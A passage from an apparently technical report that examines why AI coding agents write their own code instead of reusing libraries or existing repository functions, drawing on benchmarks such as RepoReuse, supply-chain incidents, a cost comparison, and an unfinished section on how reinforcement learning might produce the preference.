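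Gu and colleagues also tested coding agents running Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 on 17 small applications, each built with six different sets of frameworks (libraries that provide a program's overall structure). The experimenter helped only by pasting error messages back to the agent. Popular sets, such as React with Express, usually worked within three attempts, while Svelte with FastAPI and SolidJS with Actix often took more than five or never worked. Popularity can't be the whole reason, since FastAPI had more GitHub stars than Django, which was among the successful frameworks. Actix also uses Rust, whose compiler rejects many mistakes that other languages let through. As in CloudAPIBench, the prompt named the tools, so the test measured how well the agents could use them, not which ones they would have chosen.

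A broader comparison at first seems to count against the familiarity view. In *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to do the same tasks with competing Python libraries. They scored the code for correctness, speed, ease of maintenance, readability and reliability, and found large differences in only 11% of comparisons. In 86% of the 188 library pairs, the library with the better score changed from model to model. If popularity decided quality, one might expect the same library to score better with every model.

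But most of the differences were small enough to change direction by chance. If each result were a coin toss, all six models would agree on about one pair in 32, or roughly six of the 188 pairs, but they agreed on 26. So something the models share, perhaps the public code they trained on or the design of the libraries, seems to favour some libraries over others. The scores are also an imprecise measure of whether a model can call a library correctly, because Zhang and colleagues relied on another language model to judge correctness and gave as much weight to the code's readability and maintenance.

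Models sometimes try to use libraries that don't exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that about 20% of the packages (called crates) in generated Rust code were invented, and that larger open models did little better than smaller ones. This is evidence of weak knowledge but not of an effect of frequency, because the figure doesn't compare common crates with rare ones. It also fits poorly with the view that models prefer writing their own code, since a model that invents a package is trying to reuse code when it could have written the function itself.

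### The familiar library against custom code: nanochat

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanochat, a repository of about 8,000 lines that covers every stage of building a small ChatGPT-style chatbot. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained why coding models had been little help in writing it. His main example involves something close to a direct choice between a well-known library and custom code.

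Nanochat trains its model on eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation in AI. Each GPU works out how the model's internal numbers should change, and the eight then combine their results. The usual way to do this in PyTorch is to wrap the model in a ready-made component called Distributed Data Parallel (DDP), which combines the results automatically as the GPUs compute them. Karpathy didn't need DDP because he had written his own routine to combine them inside the optimizer, the part of the program that applies the changes. The language models kept recommending DDP anyway.

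Karpathy thought the models had "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things". They kept misreading his code as an ordinary PyTorch project, used deprecated functions and added unwanted error handling. He found them more useful for boilerplate (standard code that varies little between projects) and for rewriting one component in Rust. He knew Rust less well, but he had a working Python version to compare against and tests to catch mistakes.

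The own-code view doesn't explain this case well. A model that tended to write things itself might have ignored Karpathy's routine, but it should then have written another one instead of pressing for a library component. The familiarity view fits better, because a lot of public PyTorch code uses DDP and none of it used Karpathy's routine. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes similar behavior in earlier work on cloud services, where models replaced a service in existing code with another provider's without the user asking.

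The nanochat case is limited evidence because it is one programmer's recollection of an unusual project, with no count of how often the models recommended DDP. DDP is also well tested, and recommending it would be good advice for most projects, so the models may have been following a sensible rule where it didn't apply. We can learn little from nanochat about how a model chooses between a library and its own new code when a project has no existing solution.

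### Caches and other familiar code

In Amplifying's tests, Fable 5 often wrote its own cache while naming Redis as the later replacement. This is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the familiarity view, since a simple version of that view predicts that Fable 5 would have used Redis from the start.

A defender of the view can reply that a short cache is also very familiar code. A Python dictionary that stores each result with an expiry time takes perhaps ten lines, and many tutorials and small projects include one. A model that writes one may be reproducing a common pattern, just as it does when it imports NumPy. The same could be true of feature flags, which in a small program may be just a file of true-or-false settings. Stripe is the familiar choice for card payments because hardly anyone publishes a home-made system for processing them.

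The reply also explains why wording affects how Fable 5 handles feature flags. In ordinary text, the name of a service usually follows a question about services, while code usually follows a request to add a feature.

However, the reply makes the view much harder to test. If both the library and the hand-written version count as familiar, the view can explain any choice after the fact. To avoid this, someone would have to measure familiarity first, for example by counting how often small public Python web projects use a dictionary, `cachetools` or Redis for caching, and then predict the models' choices from those counts. Jain and colleagues' use of The Stack v2 shows that such counting is possible.

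Familiarity with public code alone also doesn't explain why custom caches became more common from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, because the stock of public code can't have changed that much between the two. The small samples or a possible change of harness could account for the rise. Otherwise, the likely explanations are a different selection of training data or a change in later training.

With this reply, the familiarity view also begins to resemble the effort-and-risk view. Short functions are both easy to write and common in hand-written form, while long ones are neither, so both views predict that models will write the short ones and import the long ones. A better test would use functions that take one line to write but that almost everyone calls from a library, such as NumPy's `linspace`, which returns evenly spaced numbers. In a program that doesn't otherwise need NumPy, the effort-and-risk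 view predicts that a model will write the line itself to avoid the dependency, while the familiarity view predicts that it will import NumPy. Twist and colleagues found needless NumPy imports, which points towards familiarity, at least for models from 2024.

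## The case that writing new code is often the sensible choice

Importing NumPy to average a short list adds a large dependency to save one line of code, and many experienced programmers would write the line themselves. Some now argue for writing much longer functions too, because a language model can produce them in minutes. If we judge by effort and risk, a coding agent that writes its own cache instead of using a library is often doing what a competent engineer would do.

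### Programmers who want fewer dependencies

Armin Ronacher, who created the Flask web framework, made this argument in *Build It Yourself* (2025), a few weeks before coding agents came into wide use. His example is `terminal_size`, a Rust package that finds the dimensions of a terminal window. It brings in three or four other packages and has had 26 releases, although the system functions beneath it have barely changed in decades. Ronacher's own version is about ten years old and still works without an update. He concedes that writing such code takes more effort at first, but says that "once it's written, it's done". He also finds it faster to have ChatGPT or Cursor write a small function than to start figuring out a dependency.

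Ronacher would still use libraries that solve hard problems, such as graphics and network protocols, and he does not want to replace Tokio, which many Rust programs use to run tasks concurrently. He sees a warning sign "when you end up using one function, but you compile hundreds". Later that year he also advised against a larger kind of library, the kind used to build AI agents. According to Willison (2025), Ronacher had found that models differ too much for the existing ones to fit well, so "you will need to build your own agent abstraction".

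Other programmers give similar reasons. The essay *Dependencies* describes working apps that break because a library stops working after a computer upgrade. *DIY vs USE* reports that Claude can now write, document and test a narrow feature in the time it once took to search for and evaluate libraries. *Building My Own Tools Instead of Reusing* argues that writing code now takes far less effort, while understanding someone else's takes as much as before.

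The second half of that claim is doubtful. A coding agent can read a library's documentation in seconds, so learning a library and writing new code have probably both become faster. These writers report their own experience and did not measure which sped up more. The same post also notes that Claude Code builds from scratch by default and doesn't mention existing tools unless the user points to them. The post's author likes building things but evidently would have liked to hear about the alternatives.

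### Compromised and invented packages

Every dependency can also give attackers a way in. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs call many language models through one interface. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported more than 40,000 downloads of malware that could steal passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Callum McMahon, who discovered the attack, had only started a local tool server through the Cursor editor, which automatically downloaded the latest version of LiteLLM.

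Karpathy responded by recommending that programmers use language models to write simple functions instead of importing packages. *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack* and *litellm Supply Chain Attack* word his remarks differently, but both report this advice and that he limited it to simple functionality.

A week later, attackers compromised axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests with 300 million weekly downloads. Karpathy (2026) found an unaffected version on his own computer. This time he called for package managers to change their defaults so that one infected release can't spread at scale to projects that don't specify an exact version. He also mentioned settings that refuse very recent releases. Neither measure involves rewriting a library, so his advice on simple functions shouldn't be read as a case against dependencies in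 general.

Hackers attacked LiteLLM a second time in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that the malicious version stayed on PyPI, Python's public package registry, for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the attack to a master key that LiteLLM had placed in a public repository in May. The company had removed the file but never revoked the key. Users had no practical way to foresee the attack.

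But they can protect themselves without rewriting the package. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, by Mozilla.ai, which offers a rival to LiteLLM, recommends fixing the exact version of each dependency and checking the file's hash, a kind of fingerprint. That would have kept out the March malware, but old versions also keep their known flaws. *YUL* (2026) cites a finding that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security issues, and proposes a design that makes agents use only the latest versions. Without other safeguards, that rule would have installed the malicious LiteLLM during its two hours on PyPI. Developers have to balance these two risks when they use a dependency, but not when they write a short function themselves.

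Agents seem slightly worse than people at choosing library versions. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in public pull requests. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, against 1.64% for people. Fixing the agents' vulnerable choices required a major upgrade more often (36.8% of cases against 12.9%), which can break the code that calls the library. But a safe version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices, so an automatic version check would catch most of them with far less work than replacing the libraries.

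Agents can also ask for packages that don't exist, like the invented Rust crates. Usually the installation fails and the agent loses a minute. But an attacker could predict a name that models often invent and publish malware under it. Checking that the package exists wouldn't then stop an agent from installing the malware.

### Where shared code is safer

*Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2022) makes the usual argument for reuse, that it saves time and reduces the chance of bugs, assuming someone has already tested the code, possibly in production. That assumption is weak for an obscure eight-line package but strong for a library that thousands of companies have used for years, because those companies have already run into the odd inputs that a new author wouldn't think to test.

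Cryptography is the clearest case for reusing existing code. A home-made encryption function can encrypt and decrypt every test message correctly and still leak the key to an attacker who measures how long the function takes to run. Even *DIY vs USE*, whose author almost never uses login libraries, advises using other people's code for cryptography. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark in which an agent has to verify a digital signature, and they would mark any home-made implementation as unsafe.

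Agents' code does not seem unusually careless overall. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with human ones and found that the agents had 37% lower odds of a "security smell", a suspicious pattern such as a password written into the code. Projects also reversed Codex's changes about half as often as human ones. These results are somewhat reassuring about short, ordinary functions, but they are weak evidence about cryptography, where the serious mistakes rarely look suspicious.

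### A cost comparison

These considerations fit into a simple inequality. Writing new code is the better choice when

`W + M + B < L + U + R`

The left side is the effort of writing and testing new code (`W`) and maintaining it (`M`), plus the expected harm from bugs and missed edge cases (`B`). The right side is the effort of finding, learning and installing a library (`L`) and upgrading it (`U`), plus the expected harm from its failures, including a security compromise (`R`). Expected harm is the chance of a problem multiplied by the damage it would do. Real decisions involve more than this; *Selecting Third-Party Libraries* (2020) identified 26 factors that developers consider.

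Take a forty-line cache first, then a parser for wikitext, the markup that Wikipedia's editors use. The numbers below are invented for illustration, in hours of an engineer's time over three years:

| Cost | Cache: new code | Cache: library | Parser: new code | Parser: library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing, or learning and installing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Maintenance, or upgrades | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12 | 2 |
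| Expected cost of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **2.5** | **40** | **5** |

For the cache, an agent writes the code almost at once and an engineer spends half an hour reviewing it. A 10% chance of a bug that takes five hours to fix adds an expected half hour. The library needs half an hour of upgrades a year, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a security compromise that takes 500 hours to clean up adds another expected half hour. New code takes less time overall, at 1.5 hours compared with 2.5 for the library.

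For the parser, by contrast, the library is the better choice. Wikitext templates can contain links, tables and other templates, and editors often leave them malformed. The table assumes a 50% chance that a new parser damages pages in a way that takes 40 hours to repair. With that risk included, writing a new parser comes to 40 hours, compared with 5 for using the library.

Language models mainly reduce `W`. If an engineer needed three hours to write the cache by hand, new code would take 4 hours in total and the library would be the better choice, so faster writing does change that decision. It doesn't change the decision about the parser, where new code would take 32 hours even if writing it took no time. The cache result is also sensitive to how much upgrading the library needs. If upgrades took only half an hour over the three years, the two options would take the same time, which is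 why Ronacher's complaint about constant updates matters so much to his case.

Agents usually choose Stripe for payments, which fits the idea that they weigh such costs. But Claude wrote 3,000 lines of code in place of two wiki packages, one of them a wikitext parser, which is evidence against that idea. An agent that simply writes whatever is quick to write would make the right choice for the cache and the wrong one for the parser. Maintenance costs may have little influence on an agent because its session usually ends before anyone has to maintain the code.

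A compromise is to copy a library's files into the project and adapt them, as *Integrating Dependencies into LLM-Assisted Projects* describes. The project keeps the library's tested code but no longer receives automatic updates, good or bad, so its developers have to notice and apply security fixes themselves.

### What human programmers do

People reimplement libraries as well. Xu, An and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reinventing the Wheels?*, searched the histories of 1,732 Android apps and 4,461 Python projects for changes in which a programmer replaced a library call with a new function, or the reverse. After checking the candidates by hand, they found 82 cases where a programmer replaced a library call, and more than twice as many where a programmer replaced their own code with a library.

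They then surveyed the programmers involved, along with 56 others recruited mostly online. Of those 56, 77% had replaced a library with their own code at some point. The most common reasons across the surveys were to reduce dependencies (21% of answers), to gain flexibility (19%) and to get a simpler solution (18%). One programmer explained, "I only needed one function". Of the 13 who answered questions about a specific replacement they had made, 12 said their own code met their expectations.

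These reasons closely match the effort-and-risk view. But when the programmers who switched to a library were asked why they hadn't used it from the start, 46% of their answers were that they hadn't known about it, 28% that it hadn't been available yet, and 14% that they hadn't known how to use it. So people often reimplement code because they don't know about a library or how to use it, rather than because they have weighed the effort and risk. An agent that behaves like a typical programmer therefore isn't necessarily behaving sensibly.

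Xu and colleagues studied only people who changed their minds, and the study predates language models that made code easy to write. Programmers who wrote a function and kept it aren't in the data, so the study doesn't show how often people choose new code to begin with.

No study appears to give agents and people the same task and compare how much each reuses. The closest comparison for outside packages comes from Singla and colleagues, whose counts average about 4.5 added dependencies per human pull request and 0.7 per agent pull request. This gap may not reflect restraint by agents, because the researchers don't know whether the two groups were doing similar work, and a few pull requests that set up new projects could add dozens of dependencies each.

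Even the number of dependencies that agents add is uncertain. Singla and colleagues' figures work out to about 24,000 additions by agents, while Twist and Zhang found 2,128 in pull requests from the same collection. Twist and Zhang covered fewer languages and ignored lock files, which list the dependencies of dependencies, but it isn't clear that this explains a more than tenfold gap. This uncertainty makes the rarity of new dependencies even weaker evidence that agents are reluctant to add them.

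### Code the project already has

The argument for writing new code is much weaker when a suitable module is already in the repository. Such a module needs no installation or account with an outside service, and an attacker can't poison it through a public registry. If an agent needs 15 minutes to find, read and call an existing cache module, that compares with 1.5 hours for new code in the example above. Reusing a package the project already depends on adds nearly as little work and risk, because its developers already have to handle the upgrades and accept the risk of compromise.

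Duplicating internal code also creates a maintenance problem that was missing from the cache example. Ma and colleagues point out that developers have to make each fix twice and that the copies can drift apart unnoticed. Huang and colleagues describe how a developer might correct the original function and miss the agent's copy. Human developers also duplicate code, and Bauer (2016) found that a lack of reuse had led to duplicate implementations at both companies studied.

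Writing new code can still be the right choice when the existing module doesn't fit, or when two parts of a program need to change independently. Otherwise, it saves time only if finding the module would take longer than writing a replacement, as it might in a large repository with unhelpful names.

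## Missing knowledge, failed search or unwillingness to reuse

When an agent rewrites a function its repository already contains, as in the `memo.py` example, the cause may be a failed search, missing knowledge or habit. Researchers can try to separate these causes by giving the agent the missing information. If the agent then calls the existing function, the cause was missing knowledge or a failed search. If it still rewrites a function that suits the task, that is evidence for the own-code view.

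The closest thing to such a test is RepoReuse, the benchmark that Ma and colleagues published in September 2026. It records which existing functions agents read and which they call as they make a series of additions to the same repository.

### How RepoReuse works

RepoReuse has 75 task chains of five turns each. In every turn, the agent adds a file of about three new functions to an established Python library, such as the charting library seaborn. The file stays in the repository, so by the fifth turn the agent can call functions it wrote in the first four. Each turn is a new session with no memory of the earlier ones.

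To create a chain, a program first maps which functions in the library call which others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then starts from an internal function that ordinary users never see, follows the map one call at a time, and collects a few functions that could serve a single task. It writes a description of the task, a reference solution that calls the collected functions, and some test inputs. Running the reference solution gives the expected outputs. From the second turn on, the search starts from the previous turn's functions, so the reference solution builds on those too. Automatic checks confirm that the reference solution calls the collected functions and passes the tests, and that an empty file fails them.

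The task description never names the repository functions the agent is supposed to find. Ma and colleagues also delete the repository's tests and Git history, which could reveal the answer. However, from the second turn on, the description lists the agent's own earlier functions, with their arguments and behaviour, and encourages the agent to reuse them. In an average turn, the reference solution calls about two repository functions and two or three of the agent's own.

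These functions are the turn's targets. The two main measures are simple fractions, and RepoReuse calculates each one separately for repository functions and for the agent's own:

`reuse(t) = targets called by the new file / all targets in turn t`

`recall(t) = targets the agent read during the turn / all targets in turn t`

The third measure covers whole chains:

`duplicated(t) = chains with a rewritten target in any turn up to t / all chains`

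A target counts as rewritten if the new file doesn't call it but calls at least 80% of the functions, other than Python's built-in ones, that the target calls. The measure excludes targets that call fewer than three such functions.

Suppose that in turn three the reference solution calls `load_table` and `sort_levels` from the repository, and `center_values` and `count_rows` from the agent's earlier work. The agent opens all of these except `sort_levels`, and its new file calls `load_table` and `count_rows`. Reuse is 1/2 for both groups, while recall is 1/2 for the repository functions and 2/2 for the agent's own. The agent missed `sort_levels`, which it never opened, and bypassed `center_values`, which it read but didn't call. If `center_values` calls five other functions and the new file calls four of them, the file has rewritten `center_values`, and the chain counts as duplicated from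 turn three onwards.

### What the agents read and what they called

Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3 in two harnesses, for 3,000 turns in total. DeepSeek reused the most code. In its better harness, it called 75.7% of the repository targets and 86.4% of its own functions, whereas Qwen called about half of the repository targets and two thirds of its own functions. Reuse varied more between models than between harnesses. Changing the harness moved a model's reuse by at most seven percentage points, while two models in the same harness could differ by 25.

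Averaged over the eight combinations, the figures changed as follows between the first turn and the last:

| Measure | Turn 1 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repository targets read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Repository targets called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Own earlier functions called | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Chains with duplicated logic | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Pass rates barely moved over the same turns, so someone who looked only at test results would not have noticed any of this.

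The fall in reading had little effect on reuse, although it looks like a failure to search. By turn five, agents were calling 61.2% of the repository targets while reading only 35.4%, so they must have called at least a quarter of the targets without opening them. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents had seen calls to these functions in their own earlier files. The agents may also have remembered some of the functions from training, since the libraries are public and widely used. In either case, an agent may have known a function that it didn't open in a given turn.

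The share of duplicated chains rises because duplicates accumulate, and the rise doesn't show that agents become more likely to create them. Once a chain contains one rewritten function, it counts as duplicated from then on, so the share can't fall. If every turn carried the same 13.8% risk as the first, about 52% of chains would be duplicated by turn five (1 − 0.862⁵), slightly more than the 50.8% in the results.

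The fall in reuse of the agents' own functions is better evidence of a decline. Every combination of model and harness read at least 98.9% of these functions, so failed search can't be the reason. But the list of earlier functions grows from about three in turn two to about 12 in turn five, which makes the relevant ones harder to pick out.

In one chain, DeepSeek reimplemented its own function after reading it. In turn four, it wrote `center_within_groups`, which subtracts each group's average from its values, and passed every test. The turn-five task needed statistics about values centred in this way, and its description listed the earlier function. DeepSeek read the function in full, then wrote the same grouping and centring logic again in a 262-line file that passed all ten tests. The reference solution called the function and needed 68 lines. DeepSeek may have rewritten the logic because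 `center_within_groups` returned plain tuples, which are awkward to calculate with. It had not chosen that format, which the turn-four description specified.

In many other turns, the agent's version did not work. Agents passed every test in only 28% to 72% of turns, depending on the combination, and those that reused more repository code generally passed more tests. This may be partly by design, because Ma and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to write tasks that depend on conventions hidden inside the existing functions, such as the order in which a function returns its results. An agent that bypasses such a function can easily get the convention wrong. When that happened, bypassing the function was a mistake, and it can't be justified as the safer choice on the effort-and-risk view.

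### The memory experiment

Ma and colleagues also varied what the task description told the agent about its earlier work. They tested only Qwen3.7-plus, in the harness with separate tools for reading and searching. The earlier files stayed in the repository in all three versions.

| Information about earlier turns | Own functions called | Repository targets read | Chains duplicated by turn 5 | Pass rate |
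|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 35.1% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

Qwen called its earlier functions no more often when its prompt included the full source code than when it had no information about them. Ma and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the agent's disposition, not its access to information.

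The experiment doesn't prove this, because the versions differed in more than the information they gave. All three included a general instruction to find existing modules and "reuse them where it makes sense", but only the version with the list of interfaces added "You are encouraged to reuse their public interfaces." Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this sentence from that of the list.

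The wording also differed in a way they don't discuss. The list of interfaces described the modules as ones the repository "already contains". The version with source code described them as files submitted in earlier rounds, and gave each one's path, length and checksum (a code for checking that a file is intact). Qwen could have treated the files as a record of past work rather than as modules it could still import.

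Having the source code in the prompt also makes copying easier, because the model can adapt a function it already has in view. So an agent that weighed only the effort of the current session might well duplicate more code when given the source, as Qwen did.

Testing two more versions would settle much of this, one with the source code and the same encouragement, and one with the list of interfaces but no encouragement. If adding encouragement to the source code raised reuse to about 68%, the low reuse with source code would reflect a default that one sentence can change. If reuse stayed near 30%, the case for unwillingness would be much stronger.

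Qwen called 67.8% of its earlier functions when it had the list, so an inability to make the calls doesn't explain most of its low reuse in the other two versions. When the source code was in the prompt, a lack of information about the functions doesn't explain it either.

However, Qwen searched less and reused less of the repository when it had the list of interfaces. It opened 13.5 files per turn and called 50.5% of the repository targets, compared with 27.7 files and 58.9% when it had no information about earlier turns. It seems to have treated the list as complete, and so missed more of the functions that weren't on it.

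### Functions that only look missed

Some of the functions that agents "missed" may not have been the right ones to call. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the functions first and then wrote a task around them, whereas a developer starts with a need and looks for code that meets it. Other good solutions may call different parts of the library, such as a public function that uses the target internally. That is sensible reuse, but RepoReuse counts only direct calls.

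RepoReuse also identifies calls by matching names in the code, so it could miss a call that the agent made in an unusual way. Its test for rewriting, which looks for calls to the same helper functions that the target uses, is even less precise. A new file that calls four of the target's five helpers may be duplicating the target or using those helpers for a different job. The test also misses any rewrite that uses none of the target's helpers. The true amount of duplication could therefore be higher or lower than the reported figures.

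Agents also had to leave existing files unchanged. A developer would often extend an earlier function that did almost what the new task needed, but the agents could only call it as it was or write something new. This restriction makes some duplication inevitable, but it also removes a complication in Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark, where the agent had to choose between editing old code and copying it.

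Agents called 74% of their own functions on average and 60% of the repository targets. This gap doesn't show that they preferred code they had written themselves, because the descriptions listed the agents' own functions and encouraged reuse but never named the repository targets. Without the list, Qwen called only 30% of its own functions and 58.9% of the repository targets.

The benchmark covers five Python libraries. It includes no results from human programmers, so it is unclear how many of the targets a skilled developer would have called.

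### Documentation for unfamiliar libraries

RepoReuse's repository functions come from well-known libraries, so the models may have seen them in training. Other researchers have tested libraries that models know little about, usually by putting the documentation in the prompt. Most measured whether the model could use the library correctly. *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) also checked whether the model used the library at all.

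Patel and colleagues took 15,000 programming problems, mostly contest-style, and supplied functions that would help solve each one, under random names that the models couldn't have seen before. Their prompt required the model to call these functions. To check whether a program depended on a supplied function, they replaced the function with a dummy that always returned the same value and looked for a change in the program's output.

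GPT-4 used the supplied functions in 83% to 90% of its programs, but GPT-3.5 used them in only 19% to 27%, despite the instruction to use them. It made little difference whether the prompt contained descriptions, examples or source code. Both models also solved fewer problems when they had to use the functions than when they could write any code. Patel and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards code that models can already write.

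A more practical reading is that GPT-4's own code was more reliable, since most of its failures came from applying the supplied functions incorrectly. Ignoring those functions would therefore have been reasonable. In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues supplied functions for analysing and editing images, which the models could not easily have replaced with a few lines of Python. Even some of the open models learned to use these functions from examples. Models in 2023 thus used unfamiliar code fairly well when they needed it, and less well when they could manage without it.

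Documentation helps models write correct calls. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) tested four models on 1,017 functions from Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy, which are less common in public code than pandas or NumPy. In each task, the model received the expected output and some code that already imported the library, and had to write the missing call. Without documentation, the models solved 18% to 41% of the tasks on average, depending on the library. For Ibis, a database library, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 23% of the tasks without documentation, 67% with the five pages that a search tool found, and 88% with the one correct page.

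These gains are partly inflated because the documentation included the example that Chen and colleagues had turned into the task. They ran a fairer test on 133 Ivy functions, using pages whose examples differed from the task. Adding the correct page raised the four models' scores from 41–56% to 66–83%. Deleting the mismatched example raised them again, probably because the models had been copying details that didn't apply.

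Tasks that combine several functions are harder. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 356 tasks for ndonnx, an array library, and numba-cuda, which runs Python code on graphics processors. Both libraries were first released in 2024. The reference solutions call an average of about five functions for ndonnx tasks and seven for numba-cuda tasks. In one version, the prompt described exactly the functions each task required, so the model didn't have to search for them.

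For three models that are small by current standards (7 to 8 billion parameters), the descriptions almost eliminated calls to non-existent functions. In the ndonnx tasks, these fell from 26% to 1.6% of library calls. But the programs still called only 47% of the required functions, up from 21%. In the numba-cuda tasks, that share rose from 26% to 53%.

More than nine in ten programs called the library at least once, so the missing calls don't amount to a refusal to use it. Some were oversights. In one task, a model left out the function that converts ordinary data into an ndonnx array, and the next call crashed. When Zhang and colleagues gave models no descriptions, they found that standalone code could also solve some of the tasks. They don't report how often models wrote such code once the descriptions were in the prompt, so we can't count the missing half as reimplementation.

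Larger models had trouble with the same tasks. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, solved 27% of the ndonnx tasks at the first attempt without the descriptions and 38% with them. In *Learning from Execution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three other models all the required documentation for both libraries, and none solved more than 57% of the tasks for either library. Some mistakes came from models that were trying to use the library. One program called `len()` on an ndonnx array, which the library doesn't support, and another used a row's sum where it needed the average.

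Source code in the prompt did not reliably replace documentation. When Zhang and colleagues added the source of the required functions to the descriptions, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score barely changed on ndonnx and fell from 25% to 5% on numba-cuda. The long listings probably distracted such a small model, so we can infer little from this result about why Qwen3.7-plus, a much more capable model, ignored the source code available to it in RepoReuse.

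Practice helped more. Li and colleagues ran the models' programs and turned the results into notes on how to use each function, which functions work together and which approaches had failed. Adding these notes to the prompt raised the share of tasks solved by 18 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues instead trained their small models on thousands of synthetic examples that call the library. This raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on ndonnx from 23% to 48%, with no documentation in the prompt. So models struggle with a new library partly because they lack experience using it, which a description of its functions doesn't provide.

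A coding agent can get some of that experience during a task, because it can run its code and read the error messages. The models in these studies mostly had to write the whole answer in one go, and they are older and weaker than current models, so today's agents probably have less trouble with new libraries than they did.

### Telling an agent to look

The main evidence on agents comes from Tessl, a company that distributes documentation written for coding agents and so has a commercial interest in showing that it works. Tessl's *A Proposed Evaluation Framework for Coding Agents* (2025) tested Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, on tasks for about 270 Python and JavaScript libraries. Claude Code also wrote the tasks and scoring criteria, and a separate instance marked the answers. The score measures how well the agent used the library's own functions and patterns. Neither people nor hidden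 tests checked the results independently.

Claude Code scored 59.7 out of 100 on its own, 81.0 with Tessl's documentation and 82.7 with the library's source code. But the unaided agent could have read the same source code, since the libraries were already installed and it could search the web. Tessl explicitly told only the aided agents to consult the material. Its engineers say an agent has little incentive to explore a library before writing code without such guidance.

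In RepoReuse, providing source code without specific encouragement did not increase Qwen's reuse of its own functions. In Tessl's test, providing source code with an instruction to consult it raised the score by 23 points. The studies used different models and measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the instruction matters more than access to the code.

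In *Fixing API Misuse*, Baker (2026) reported that Tessl's later results showed an average improvement of 17% across more than 300 libraries, about half the 35% in the earlier report. The agent's scores rose by about 40% on libraries where it initially scored below 60, but didn't improve on average where it initially scored above 80. Documentation seems to help mainly where the agent's knowledge is weak. The earlier report also found that agents did better with more popular libraries, but the correlation was weak (0.16).

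None of this shows whether an agent would have chosen the library. According to AI Native Dev's *How New Libraries Saw a 50% Improvement* (2025), a podcast episode with one of Tessl's researchers, the tasks told the agent to use the library, so they measured how well it followed that request.

### How much each explanation can claim

Failed search explains less than half of the missed repository functions in RepoReuse's first turn. On average, agents failed to call 35.5% of the repository functions but left only 16.4% unread. Even if they called none of the unread functions, failed search would account for only 46% of the misses, and agents had opened at least some of the code for the rest. This calculation doesn't work for later turns, because agents called so many functions without reading them. Agents nearly always read the functions they had written themselves, so failed search explains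 almost none of their failures to reuse those.

Missing knowledge explains much more of the failure to reuse code when the library is new to the model and the task combines several of the library's functions. It may be the main reason with small and older models. It is a weak explanation when an agent doesn't reuse functions that it wrote a turn or two earlier and has just reread.

The memory experiment gives the best available estimate of unwillingness, though it covers only one model, Qwen. Out of every 100 of its own functions that the reference solution called, Qwen called about 29 when it had the source code and 68 when it had the list and the encouragement. The difference is about 39 functions that Qwen could call but by default did not. This fits the report's definition of a preference only loosely, because the different wording may have left Qwen unsure whether the files were still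 there.

The agents didn't call the remaining 32 even when encouraged to. Across all the models, that group ranged from 14% to 33% of their own functions. This share is an upper limit on any preference for new code that persists when agents are told to reuse existing code. The true figure is likely lower, because some of those functions probably didn't suit the agent's approach to the task.

These results don't fit the strong own-code view, that a model writes its own version whatever it knows. They don't fit a strict familiarity view either, because the agents called about three quarters of their own functions even though those functions were absent from the training data. The effort-and-risk view can explain why models bypass functions they are likely to misuse. It explains DeepSeek's 262 lines less well, unless the agent counted only the effort of finishing the current turn.

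## How reinforcement learning on code tasks could produce the preference

When Qwen's prompt included its earlier source code but didn't specifically encourage reuse, it called only 29% of the earlier functions that the reference solution called. Reinforcement learning could produce this tendency without anyone intending it, because it trains a model to repeat whatever passed the tests. If a model's own code passes slightly more often than code that calls a library, training should gradually move the model towards writing its own.

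### How one update changes the choice

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a common training algorithm. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. GRPO then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in attempts that scored above the group's average and less likely to repeat the choices in those that scored below it.

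Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task that it can solve either by calling a library or by writing its own function. It calls the library in 40 attempts, of which 24 pass, and writes its own function in 60, of which 48 pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.72. Each attempt is credited with its score minus the average, so a pass earns 0.28 and a failure loses 0.72. The library attempts total 24 × 0.28 − 16 × 0.72 = −4.8, and the own-code attempts total +4.8. The model therefore becomes less likely to call the library, even though most attempts that used it passed.

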